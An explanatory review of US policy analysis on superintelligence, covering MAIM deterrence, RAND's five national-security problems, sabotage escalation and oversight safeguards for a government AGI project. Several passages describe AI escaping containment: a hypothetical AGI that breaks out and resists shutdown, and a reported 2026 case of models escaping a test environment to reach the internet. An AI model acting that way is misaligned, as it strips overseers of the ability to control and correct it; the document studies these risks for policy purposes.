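# How national-security analysts see the executive branch's role as AI nears superintelligence

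## The main texts and why they make superintelligence a matter for the executive branch

Since early 2025, a fairly small group of national-security analysts has asked what the US executive branch, including the armed forces and intelligence agencies, should do as AI approaches and then surpasses human ability. Much of their writing is about China or the American companies that build AI, and some is about how a President would decide what to do if one of those companies or a rival state suddenly pulled far ahead.

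Most of the argument comes from three bodies of work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat advanced AI much as Cold War strategists treated nuclear weapons, and describe a form of deterrence by sabotage that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The second comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organization that started a project on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in December 2023. The project's central text is a February 2025 paper by Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, and his colleague Joel Predd. A month later, Mitre presented the argument to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The third comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It includes several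 longer reports and two short 2025 commentaries, *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* and *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence*. The commentaries are much more cautious about using AGI as a basis for policy.

### The authors and their interests

Dan Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. His two co-authors come from industry. Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and, according to the rocket company Relativity Space, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American strength in AI, in 2021. He took over Relativity Space in March 2025, the month *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, and still runs it. A New York Times report that month, *Eric Schmidt Joins Relativity Space as C E O* (2025), mentions his personal investments in aerospace and defense, including drone research and AI. These investments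 are relevant because *Superintelligence Strategy* urges states to expand drone manufacturing.

Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its Superintelligence Labs. The paper's preference for light regulation over nationalization suits someone in that job, although he took it three months after publishing the paper. He also endorsed the judgment that a project to automate AI research completely is "currently ill-advised", which does little to promote a frontier lab.

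RAND, by contrast, often advises the branch of government that pays it, since federal agencies come first in the list of research sponsors in its *How We're Funded*. The AGI work, however, is funded by operating income and philanthropic gifts, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, and RAND says donors have no influence over findings. The donors it lists for the parent division include Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and several of them have long funded work on AI catastrophe. In October 2023, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $10.5 million for its chief executive to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy's listed uses for the grant include a policy training program and a China research center but do not name the AGI project.

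Hendrycks and his co-authors thank Tallinn in their acknowledgements and cite Mitre and Predd on strategic surprise. The two groups do not work in isolation, so any agreement between them is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### AGI, superintelligence and intelligence recursion

Mitre defines AGI as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, but doesn't specify how many tasks or which humans. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) finds definitions ranging from the automation of economically useful thinking to a new form of superhuman life. The vagueness has practical effects. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the advice participants gave in RAND's crisis exercises depended on what they took AGI to be.

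Hendrycks and colleagues would rather drop the term. Their reason is that AI ability is jagged. In 2024 models could solve complex physics problems and still miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". Abilities arrive at different times, so no finish line exists at which anyone could declare AGI achieved, and a system might threaten national security years before it can fold laundry. They ask governments to watch three capabilities instead:

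- highly sophisticated cyberattack,
- expert-level virology,
- fully autonomous AI research and development.

An agency can at least try to test for each of these, which is more than anyone can do for "general intelligence".

They still use the word "superintelligence" for AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though their own objection may apply to this word too. The paper's appendix drops "cognitive" and extends the definition to "virtually all tasks", presumably including physical ones. They use the word to mark the far end of a process, and the process is the part that matters for strategy.

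*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation, which then designs the one after. Suppose a company builds one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Their raw labor would equal that of a million researchers. Progress would speed up by much less, because experiments still take chips and time. The paper supposes an overall speedup of ten, which is an illustration and not a derived estimate. At that rate, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. One presidential term would span forty years of progress at the old pace, and each annual budget from Congress would have to cover ten years of it.

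*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a recursion run at full speed would, by default, end in loss of control, but that states will be tempted anyway because of what the winner might gain. It describes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack, but the rival's nuclear deterrent would still work. A state with a strategic monopoly could defeat the deterrent too. AI might locate submarines in a "transparent ocean", pinpoint mobile missile launchers, or make missile defense good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. The first state to gain such a monopoly would keep its advantage for years, or indefinitely.

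Facing that prospect, officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the AI rather than come second. The paper compares this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

The paper's own evidence weakens its argument that recursion leads to monopoly. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that even if a superintelligence designed a working missile shield, how fast a country could build it might depend on its existing factories. If construction took years, rivals would have time to respond. This makes a monopoly less likely than the paper's starker passages suggest, though it does little to reassure a government that fears one.

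### RAND's five problems

Mitre opened his Senate testimony by asking what the U.S. government would do if a leading AI company announced that its forthcoming model could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. The balance between cyber offense and defense could shift sharply, and officials might learn of it from a press release, because a private company had built the model. Mitre sorted what might follow into five problems.

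He calls one of these "wonder weapons", the sudden arrival of a decisive capability. His example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" and leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. The first to hold such a capability could upset the military balance in key regions, and the hope of getting it speeds up the race.

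Systemic shifts are slower and come from armed forces everywhere adopting AGI rather than from a single decisive weapon. Adoption changes whether the advantage lies with hiding or finding, precision or mass, and central or dispersed command. Mitre relies on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. A government that fears systemic shifts will therefore spend on procurement, training and networks rather than hurry toward a breakthrough, as it would if it feared wonder weapons, the previous problem.

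Mitre uses "empowered nonexperts" to mean people who could not build a dangerous weapon today but might with help. AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step and adapting it to the learner's situation. He grants that there is a large gap between knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction and building one, but thinks that AI agents able to carry out some of the steps will make that gap smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues add that some models without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks, though these results are better evidence of knowledge than of laboratory skill.

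Artificial entities are AI systems autonomous enough to count as actors in their own right. Mitre imagined an AGI with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box" and operate across the internet, pursuing unintended aims and resisting attempts to switch it off. In March 2025 this was the most speculative item on the list. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated test environment and gaining unauthorized access to the internet, as the CNAS analysts Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan noted in a later commentary. The incident matches the first step of Mitre's example, though it falls well short of an AI system becoming an independent actor.

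Finally, instability can arise even if AGI is never built. States' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible and whether the first mover would gain an advantage may matter as much as the technology, because a government that thinks its rival is about to win may strike or arm early. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Mitre's colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise see serious danger to the United States in an all-out race driven by the expectation of an enduring lead.

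NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes remarks in which Mitre stressed that easing one problem can worsen another. For example, a crash program to develop a wonder weapon first would alarm rivals, and tight limits on who may use a model, meant to address the malicious mentor problem, could slow the army's own adoption of it. Mitre offered the five problems to the senators as a "rubric" for judging how well the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI. One can use them to assess either a government-run AGI project or a lightly regulated private industry, but they do not settle who should control AGI.

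In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre went further and asked the government to do three things. He said national-security officials should understand the current state of the technology, which is hard because the government does not develop it. They should look for military uses, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and give operators the computing power and networks to experiment. They should also plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a technological surprise that puts China ahead. The executive branch already does this kind of work through intelligence, weapons development and contingency planning. The request about military uses is the most likely to cause trouble, because a rival that sees the Pentagon looking for wonder weapons has a new reason to fear the instability Mitre describes.

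### Doubts about AGI as a basis for policy

Some analysts in this community don't think the government should organize its plans around AGI. In July 2025 CNAS welcomed the absence of the term from the White House's new AI Action Plan. It argued that AGI is an arbitrary label of interest to industry insiders, that talk of its imminence brings the labs users, data and revenue, and that the country lacks evidence-based plans for deploying and adopting the AI it already has. The December commentary from CNAS is also doubtful, saying that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it, but it still calls on policymakers to take precautions against the worst outcomes. RAND's own position is similar. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd accept that timelines are uncertain but plan for AGI because assuming it away would leave the country "intellectually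 bankrupt" if it came.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Lichtenberg reports that Wang responded by saying that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models are clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. Wang named know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation as the remaining obstacles. The July commentary gives good grounds for discounting such a statement from an executive whose company expects to spend at least $135 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure. But the proof does not depend on his word, and it makes it hard to attribute talk of very capable AI mainly to marketing. It also weakens the December commentary's doubt about whether AGI is possible, although a result in one field cannot settle that question.

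The complaint about definitions has held up much better. A machine that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis may or may not count as AGI, depending on the definition, so a policy that takes effect "when AGI arrives" still has no agreed starting point. This favors the approach of Hendrycks and his co-authors, who tie decisions to particular capabilities. Wang's own forecast concerns one of the three they list.

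### Which powers lie where

Hendrycks and colleagues write mostly about what "states" should do. In the United States, the power to act is divided among the branches of government, and the executive holds the powers that can be used fastest. The President commands the armed forces, directs the intelligence agencies, conducts diplomacy and controls most classified information. He would therefore initiate any effort to spy on or sabotage a foreign AI project, although the law requires him to approve covert action in writing and to notify Congress's intelligence committees.

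The President has less power of his own over companies at home, where most of his authority comes from Congress. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports under a 2018 statute, to license sales of high-end AI chips. They also expect any "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence to rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President put defense orders ahead of other orders and allocate materials. Congress can amend either law, and most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

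Only Congress can appropriate money, declare war, and create new legal duties for AI developers, such as mandatory testing. An AI treaty with China would need the consent of two thirds of the senators voting.

The courts decide whether the President and his agencies have stayed within the Constitution and the statutes. In the best-known precedent, the steel seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Since 2024 federal judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which makes it riskier to stretch an old law to cover a new technology. But courts act only when someone with a concrete injury sues. An AI company under government orders could sue within days, while probably no one would ever sue over a secret operation against a foreign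 data center.

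## Deterring rival states

A secret operation against a foreign datacenter is the kind of act that MAIM relies on. The argument that Hendrycks and colleagues make for it has five premises:

1. If a rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival can dominate every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. If the rival loses control of it, the superintelligence itself threatens everyone.
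3. A state that sees a rival getting close will therefore prefer sabotage to waiting.
4. Large AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect.
5. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project will not try for a monopoly in the first place.

Conclusion: the threat of sabotage will deter bids for a strategic monopoly.

The first two premises give a government a reason to act before it settles how hard superintelligence is to control, because it has to fear either a rival that controls the superintelligence or the superintelligence itself.

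The fourth premise depends on how companies build AI today. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in datacenters too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The premise would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models across many small or hidden sites.

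Hendrycks and his co-authors offer MAIM both as a forecast and as a policy. They deny advocating attacks, but they want states to keep one another's AI projects vulnerable. If a President accepts the forecast that China may attack American datacenters, the natural response is to guard them, but under the policy he would leave them somewhat exposed. Because American companies are ahead, MAIM would restrain the United States before it restrained China.

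### The escalation ladder

The mildest step is espionage. The CIA would look for informants inside a Chinese lab, the National Security Agency (NSA) would intercept the lab's communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would study satellite images of its datacenters. Covert sabotage goes further, for example by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The CIA normally carries out covert action, though the military hackers of Cyber Command could do some of it. Cyber Command would also carry out any open cyberattack on a datacenter's cooling or power supply. The President could go further still and order strikes on datacenters through the Secretary of Defense. The military's Indo-Pacific Command would probably carry out any strikes against China.

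Hendrycks and Khoja note that national-security agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job, even when the stakes are low. The early steps may therefore get little attention in the White House, and a President could find himself partway up the escalation ladder because of decisions that officials considered routine.

China might also escalate against American AI projects. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists its options. It could start with cyberattacks, or secretly hire criminals to cut fiber-optic cables. It could assassinate leading researchers or fire conventional missiles at datacenters and the power grid. At the extreme, it could use nuclear weapons on AI facilities, or explode them high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the continental United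 States. Delaney thinks these attacks are much less likely the more severe they are. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would handle much of the defense against the milder attacks, and the Pentagon would have to deal with the rest.

To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. The main threshold they propose for an attack is an intelligence recursion. They would also put large datacenters in remote places, so a strike would kill fewer people, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from datacenters that only run chatbots. In Washington, the State Department would negotiate the thresholds and inspections. The Commerce Department could make location-reporting chips a condition of export licenses, and the Energy Department's laboratories, which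 have long experience with nuclear verification, could help develop the inspection methods.

Inspection may be the hardest of these measures to agree on. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In one, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need deep access to each country's economic and military secrets. They propose instead a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. That might help with weapons, but it would do little to reveal an intelligence recursion inside a commercial lab.

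MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a system of deterrence they can verify. The original paper proposes to end it through a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with people watching each stage. This would require Washington and Beijing to cooperate closely on the activity each had been threatening to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would push them toward cooperation, because wary rivals won't accept limits that nobody can enforce.

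### Whether the threat would work

MAIM requires each government to know roughly how advanced the other's AI is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that this is possible. (Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.) Spies can count chips and datacenters, but better algorithms are much harder to detect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American labs had on comparable models, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold worries about errors in both directions. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new model design and act too late. If each side suspects that the other is about to strike, both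 have a reason to strike first.

Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had raised a similar objection in March 2025. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their warning that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the danger. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. But a doctrine of sabotage makes misreadings more dangerous, because a government that overestimates its rival may attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja think frightened states would attack even without such a doctrine, but this is premise 3, which the critics don't accept.

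Another objection is that AI improves by degrees, so it offers no red line as obvious as a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because the United States could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion would be a clear enough threshold, and that vague threats can also deter. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the US power grid.

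The power-grid example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same threat, from the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If an ambiguous nuclear threat has protected the power grid, it might protect datacenters too. MAIM would then fail to restrain the United States, the country most likely to reach superintelligence first.

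The RAND critics also doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. And a government loses its project whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would still be useful. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and by ignoring repeated warnings it would reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which presumably include strikes. This is a more modest claim than the original one, that no state would dare to race.

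They also reject RAND's description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. Beijing and Washington would probably each claim to be the defender.

The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence has caused much confusion. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction work, including visible attacks, clear attribution and weapons that survive a first strike. They find that each is either absent or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison was meant only to help explain the idea. They argue that nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM works by preemption, and that a state may fear sabotage even if it would never learn who was responsible. They offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program as a closer parallel.

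This answers the list of seven, but it gives up the best evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. Mazarr, writing after the reply, argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a policy. The Iranian parallel is not reassuring either. The United States and Iran were in open conflict by March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Wildeford and Delaney had written that most people considered missile attacks on datacenters "beyond the pale". That norm now looks weaker, though these strikes came during a war over other issues.

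Delaney tries to quantify the argument in a later essay. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are personal judgments, and a six-month delay is much less than the lasting restraint that Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for. Delaney's second step also counts actual attacks, which in nuclear deterrence would mean that the policy had failed.

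James Fearon, a political scientist and one of the Perry World House authors, disputes premise 1. He doesn't think AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence. A disarming first strike would have to destroy nearly every submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at once, using a plan nobody could test in advance. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its launch systems off from outside networks. Missile defense faces even worse obstacles, and even a perfect system wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon argues that even a country whose defense industry AGI had transformed could not safely conquer North Korea, and that there is less reason to take extreme measures for fear that China will get AGI first.

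If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state has much less to fear from a rival that keeps control of its superintelligence. Premise 2 would still hold, since nuclear weapons offer little protection against an AI that has escaped everyone's control. But it would support a different case for MAIM, in which the American government has as much reason to worry about its own companies as about China's.

Fearon's argument may not reassure anyone, because leaders act on their beliefs about AGI. Mitre gave the senators this warning, and Karl Mueller repeats it in the same collection. Mueller also raises the possibility that China would not attack even if it fell behind. Chinese leaders may be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, they would want to spy on American labs and would have no reason to wreck them.

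### Resilience, superiority and intervention

The "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, is meant to discourage attacks by limiting what they could achieve. They want to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop defenses against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to get the country through the transition without a disaster, whoever is ahead, and to leave its leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Most of the work would fall to the Pentagon and the civilian agencies that protect infrastructure.

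Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", has much in common with Rideout but adds a formal promise between the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also gather as much intelligence as it could on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with a series of dangers along the way and no single moment at which one country could take over. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, a serious danger of this sort that gave no state an obvious advantage.

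The concealed datacenters in Mazarr's plan would be harder to attack, but they would also make it harder for China to tell what the United States is doing, and Mazarr accepts that mistaken fears could lead to war. Hardening and backup systems avoid this problem and also help against accidents and terrorists. This fits Jackson's (2026) argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience can provide a competitive advantage.

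Bill Drexel takes almost the opposite view from Mazarr in an April 2025 CNAS report, arguing that near-equal capabilities are themselves dangerous and that the United States should seek decisive superiority. A close race encourages both sides to cut corners, as Miles Brundage argues in his Perry World House paper. But Brundage blames the speed of the competition, and a country trying to pull decisively ahead would have to go even faster. A Chinese strategist who shared Drexel's reasoning would give Beijing the same advice. RAND has described a study in which the race could become a prisoner's dilemma, with each country pressing on for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge.

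In another of the papers, Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when nobody can be sure what a rival has, so a fast and open race might be safer than a slow and opaque one. Her argument depends on openness, but a government that believes it is close to a decisive lead has strong reason to hide its progress.

The most detailed advice about acting against China comes from CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former national-security official in the Obama administration. Stokes argues that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into power, so he does not assume that building it brings dominance. He considers five ways AGI might shift the balance of power, each with limits: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects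 at home and abroad. He also doubts that AGI is the overriding goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, though it is moving up Beijing's list of priorities.

He then divides the future into four phases. At first both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then only one has it, and finally both do. The phases might blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived, which would cause the most trouble for a President deciding whether to intervene while China was on the cusp.

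Stokes wants the government to prepare for that decision with an exercise that tests when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. He wants it to consider options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and preventive military strikes on datacenters. He said in September 2026 that agencies including the Pentagon and the NSA should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He also wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, although he concedes that for decades American intelligence has not been organized to steal technological secrets.

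William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to strike Chinese datacenters over how China might use them in future. An exercise is much safer than a strike and might persuade officials that intervention would fail, but it would be hard to explain to Beijing if word got out. Stokes's own analysis is another reason for a President to hesitate, because if AGI doesn't automatically bring dominance, it is a weak justification for risking war with a nuclear power. Stealing the technology could narrow a Chinese lead and would be less dangerous than bombing the datacenters.

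### Where the proposals collide

Analysts disagree most sharply about whether to protect American datacenters. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr want them to survive an attack, so that nobody has a reason to try one. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavily hardening projects could panic rivals, who would lose milder ways of stopping them. Even the choice of a building site or a security standard therefore depends on which theory the government accepts. Delaney suggests that a supporter of MAIM should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into American projects and damage them without using missiles. That advice would conflict with officials' responsibility to protect the labs from Chinese spies.

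The proposals also differ on what balance of power to seek. MAIM is supposed to prevent any state from gaining a decisive lead, while Mazarr wants the United States to stay roughly level with China or ahead. Drexel thinks rough equality is the problem and recommends decisive superiority, which Beijing could see as the kind of bid for dominance that states are supposed to sabotage under MAIM. A President who followed Drexel would need to protect American projects from attack, and so would move closer to Rideout on datacenters, even though Rideout isn't a plan for winning.

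Mazarr's proposed pledge not to attack Chinese projects is also hard to reconcile with Stokes's proposed rehearsals for attacking them. Governments plan for wars they have promised not to start, but this pledge would have to reassure China, which already distrusts the United States. The two governments could discuss the pledge through the channel for further AI talks that Trump and Xi Jinping told their representatives to set up when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

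All of these strategies would benefit from better intelligence on China's AI projects, so the President could order more of it before choosing among them. But the United States could use the same informant or hacked server to learn of a breakthrough, steal the model, or ruin the training run. If Chinese security officers found American spies inside a leading lab, they would have little way of knowing which of these the President intended.

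## The government and the AI companies

Private companies run the leading American AI projects, so a President worried about superintelligence would have to decide how much control to take over them. A table in *Superintelligence Strategy* gives three options. The government could stay out of domestic AI altogether, pass "light-touch legislation" such as mandatory testing and clearer liability, or nationalize the industry. Hendrycks and colleagues choose the middle option, as they do in every other row.

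These analysts reject the hands-off option because they think AI favors attackers in biology and cybersecurity, the two fields that worry them most. An engineered virus could spread long before anyone had a cure, and the operators of power grids and water plants often leave software flaws unfixed for years. If a model had an expert virologist's skills and a company published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody could take them back.

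Their case against nationalization is less direct. They argue mainly against a government project to win a strategic monopoly, which the table puts in the same "high control" column. But that column also contains "Pause AI", which is nearly the opposite. A government could take over the labs to slow them down. They would presumably object to this for the same reason they object to a moratorium, that rival states would not slow down too.

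### What light-touch rules would give the executive

The executive has a strong claim to a role in testing because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified, so a company can't easily tell whether its model would give away something dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the government to test whether a model could help an amateur build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, or make the work much easier for an expert. Some of this testing already happens voluntarily. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) reports that Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, to assess its models' nuclear risks.

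Testing would be mandatory, but a company would not need a license to operate. Hendrycks and his co-authors think good practice changes too quickly for licensing, and that most agencies know too little to run it. They would rather presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their AI to cause serious harm, which would give companies a financial reason to keep improving their safeguards. An executive agency might therefore find that a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, but it would have no license to withhold. A court could penalize the company only after the harm was done, and no company could cover the damages from a pandemic.

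Liability may also make companies less willing to cooperate, so stricter liability could leave the government knowing less unless companies have some legal protection. Egan and colleagues cite a report that one leading developer received legal advice not to work with the government on assessing weapons risks, because of possible liability and regulation. They suggest that the White House consider legal protections for companies that share information.

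On security, the government would mostly help companies protect themselves. Officials would share what they know about foreign hackers' methods, and lawmakers would revise the anti-discrimination rules that Hendrycks and his co-authors say prevent rigorous background checks. The government would also share information about people whom AI developers had fired and judged to be serious security risks. That information could be used to blacklist employees who complain about safety. Egan and colleagues cite firings at Google, Meta and OpenAI as evidence that technology companies retaliate against people who raise concerns.

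These measures are meant to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to leak a model, but they would not stop Chinese intelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it could take years to shut out the most capable states, and that the attempt would drive away talent. At most American AI companies, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers, and many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance.

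The export licenses for high-end chips would list the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with good records could skip the application if they reported every resale or move. More officers would visit datacenters and use tamper-evident cameras to help check that the chips were still there. Location-reporting chips would time signals from several known landmarks, a method accurate enough to show which country a chip is in.

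A President can use the same licensing power to loosen controls. Janet Egan and James Sanders argue, according to CNAS (2026), that the decision to allow sales of H200s and other advanced chips threatens a key American advantage over China. The controls therefore depend heavily on what each President wants from them.

### The case for a government project

Other analysts have expected or wanted the government to go much further. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the essays as an aggressive call to seize a strategic monopoly. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI.

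The usual reason for a single government AGI project is to beat China, but there are also security and safety arguments for one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined states without government help. Competition also weakens companies' safety promises. When the paper was written, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single government project would have no domestic competitor and could set one threshold for pausing development.

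The President might be able to achieve nearly the same effect as nationalization without taking ownership of anything. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the President might be able to use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether he could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

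Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine the project as a desert compound that Chinese satellites could easily find. The commission's plan, by contrast, included multiyear contracts for private AI and datacenter companies. Hendrycks and his co-authors set out the possible outcomes as a tree that begins with China's decision whether to sabotage the project. If China does, the United States and China are already in a serious confrontation. If it doesn't, one of them pulls ahead and may lose control of an intelligence recursion, and losing control leads to "omnicide", the death of everyone.

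If the leading country keeps control and builds a superweapon, it can crush the other. If the United States kept control but failed to build one, it would still have made an open bid for dominance, which Beijing would condemn as a severe escalation. The paper concludes that such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation.

The tree shows how few of the outcomes are good, but it has no probabilities, so it can't establish which outcome is typical. Delaney's estimates, which cover American AI development in general, imply about a 42% chance of a Chinese attack that causes a serious delay. The tree also has no branch in which the United States starts a project and then stops to negotiate. Still, it shows that an AGI Manhattan Project can provoke military preemption, though CNAS's commentary in The Dispatch (2025) puts the two at opposite ends of the debate.

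### Safeguards for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but warns that a careless government project could damage national security more than leaving development to the companies would. The report draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, and proposes seven safeguards.

Several proposals are meant to get bad news to top officials quickly. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Urgent warnings would go to the President through a system like CRITIC, which the government has used since 1959 for intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than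 one.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, but a pause longer than an hour or so would need approval from increasingly senior people, which limits the damage.

The President could also halt the project on his own, but before he could restart it, a civilian board of technical experts would have to review the evidence that it was safe to continue. A supermajority of the board would also have to approve the main training run, the later training that refines the model, the model's use inside the project, and its access to new systems. Nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project would probably have to pause.

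The remaining safeguards include:

- internal auditors and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe,
- a division to follow foreign AI projects and plan for emergencies, including a power grab from within the project,
- research on verifying international agreements,
- limits on how far AI systems could automate the project's own research.

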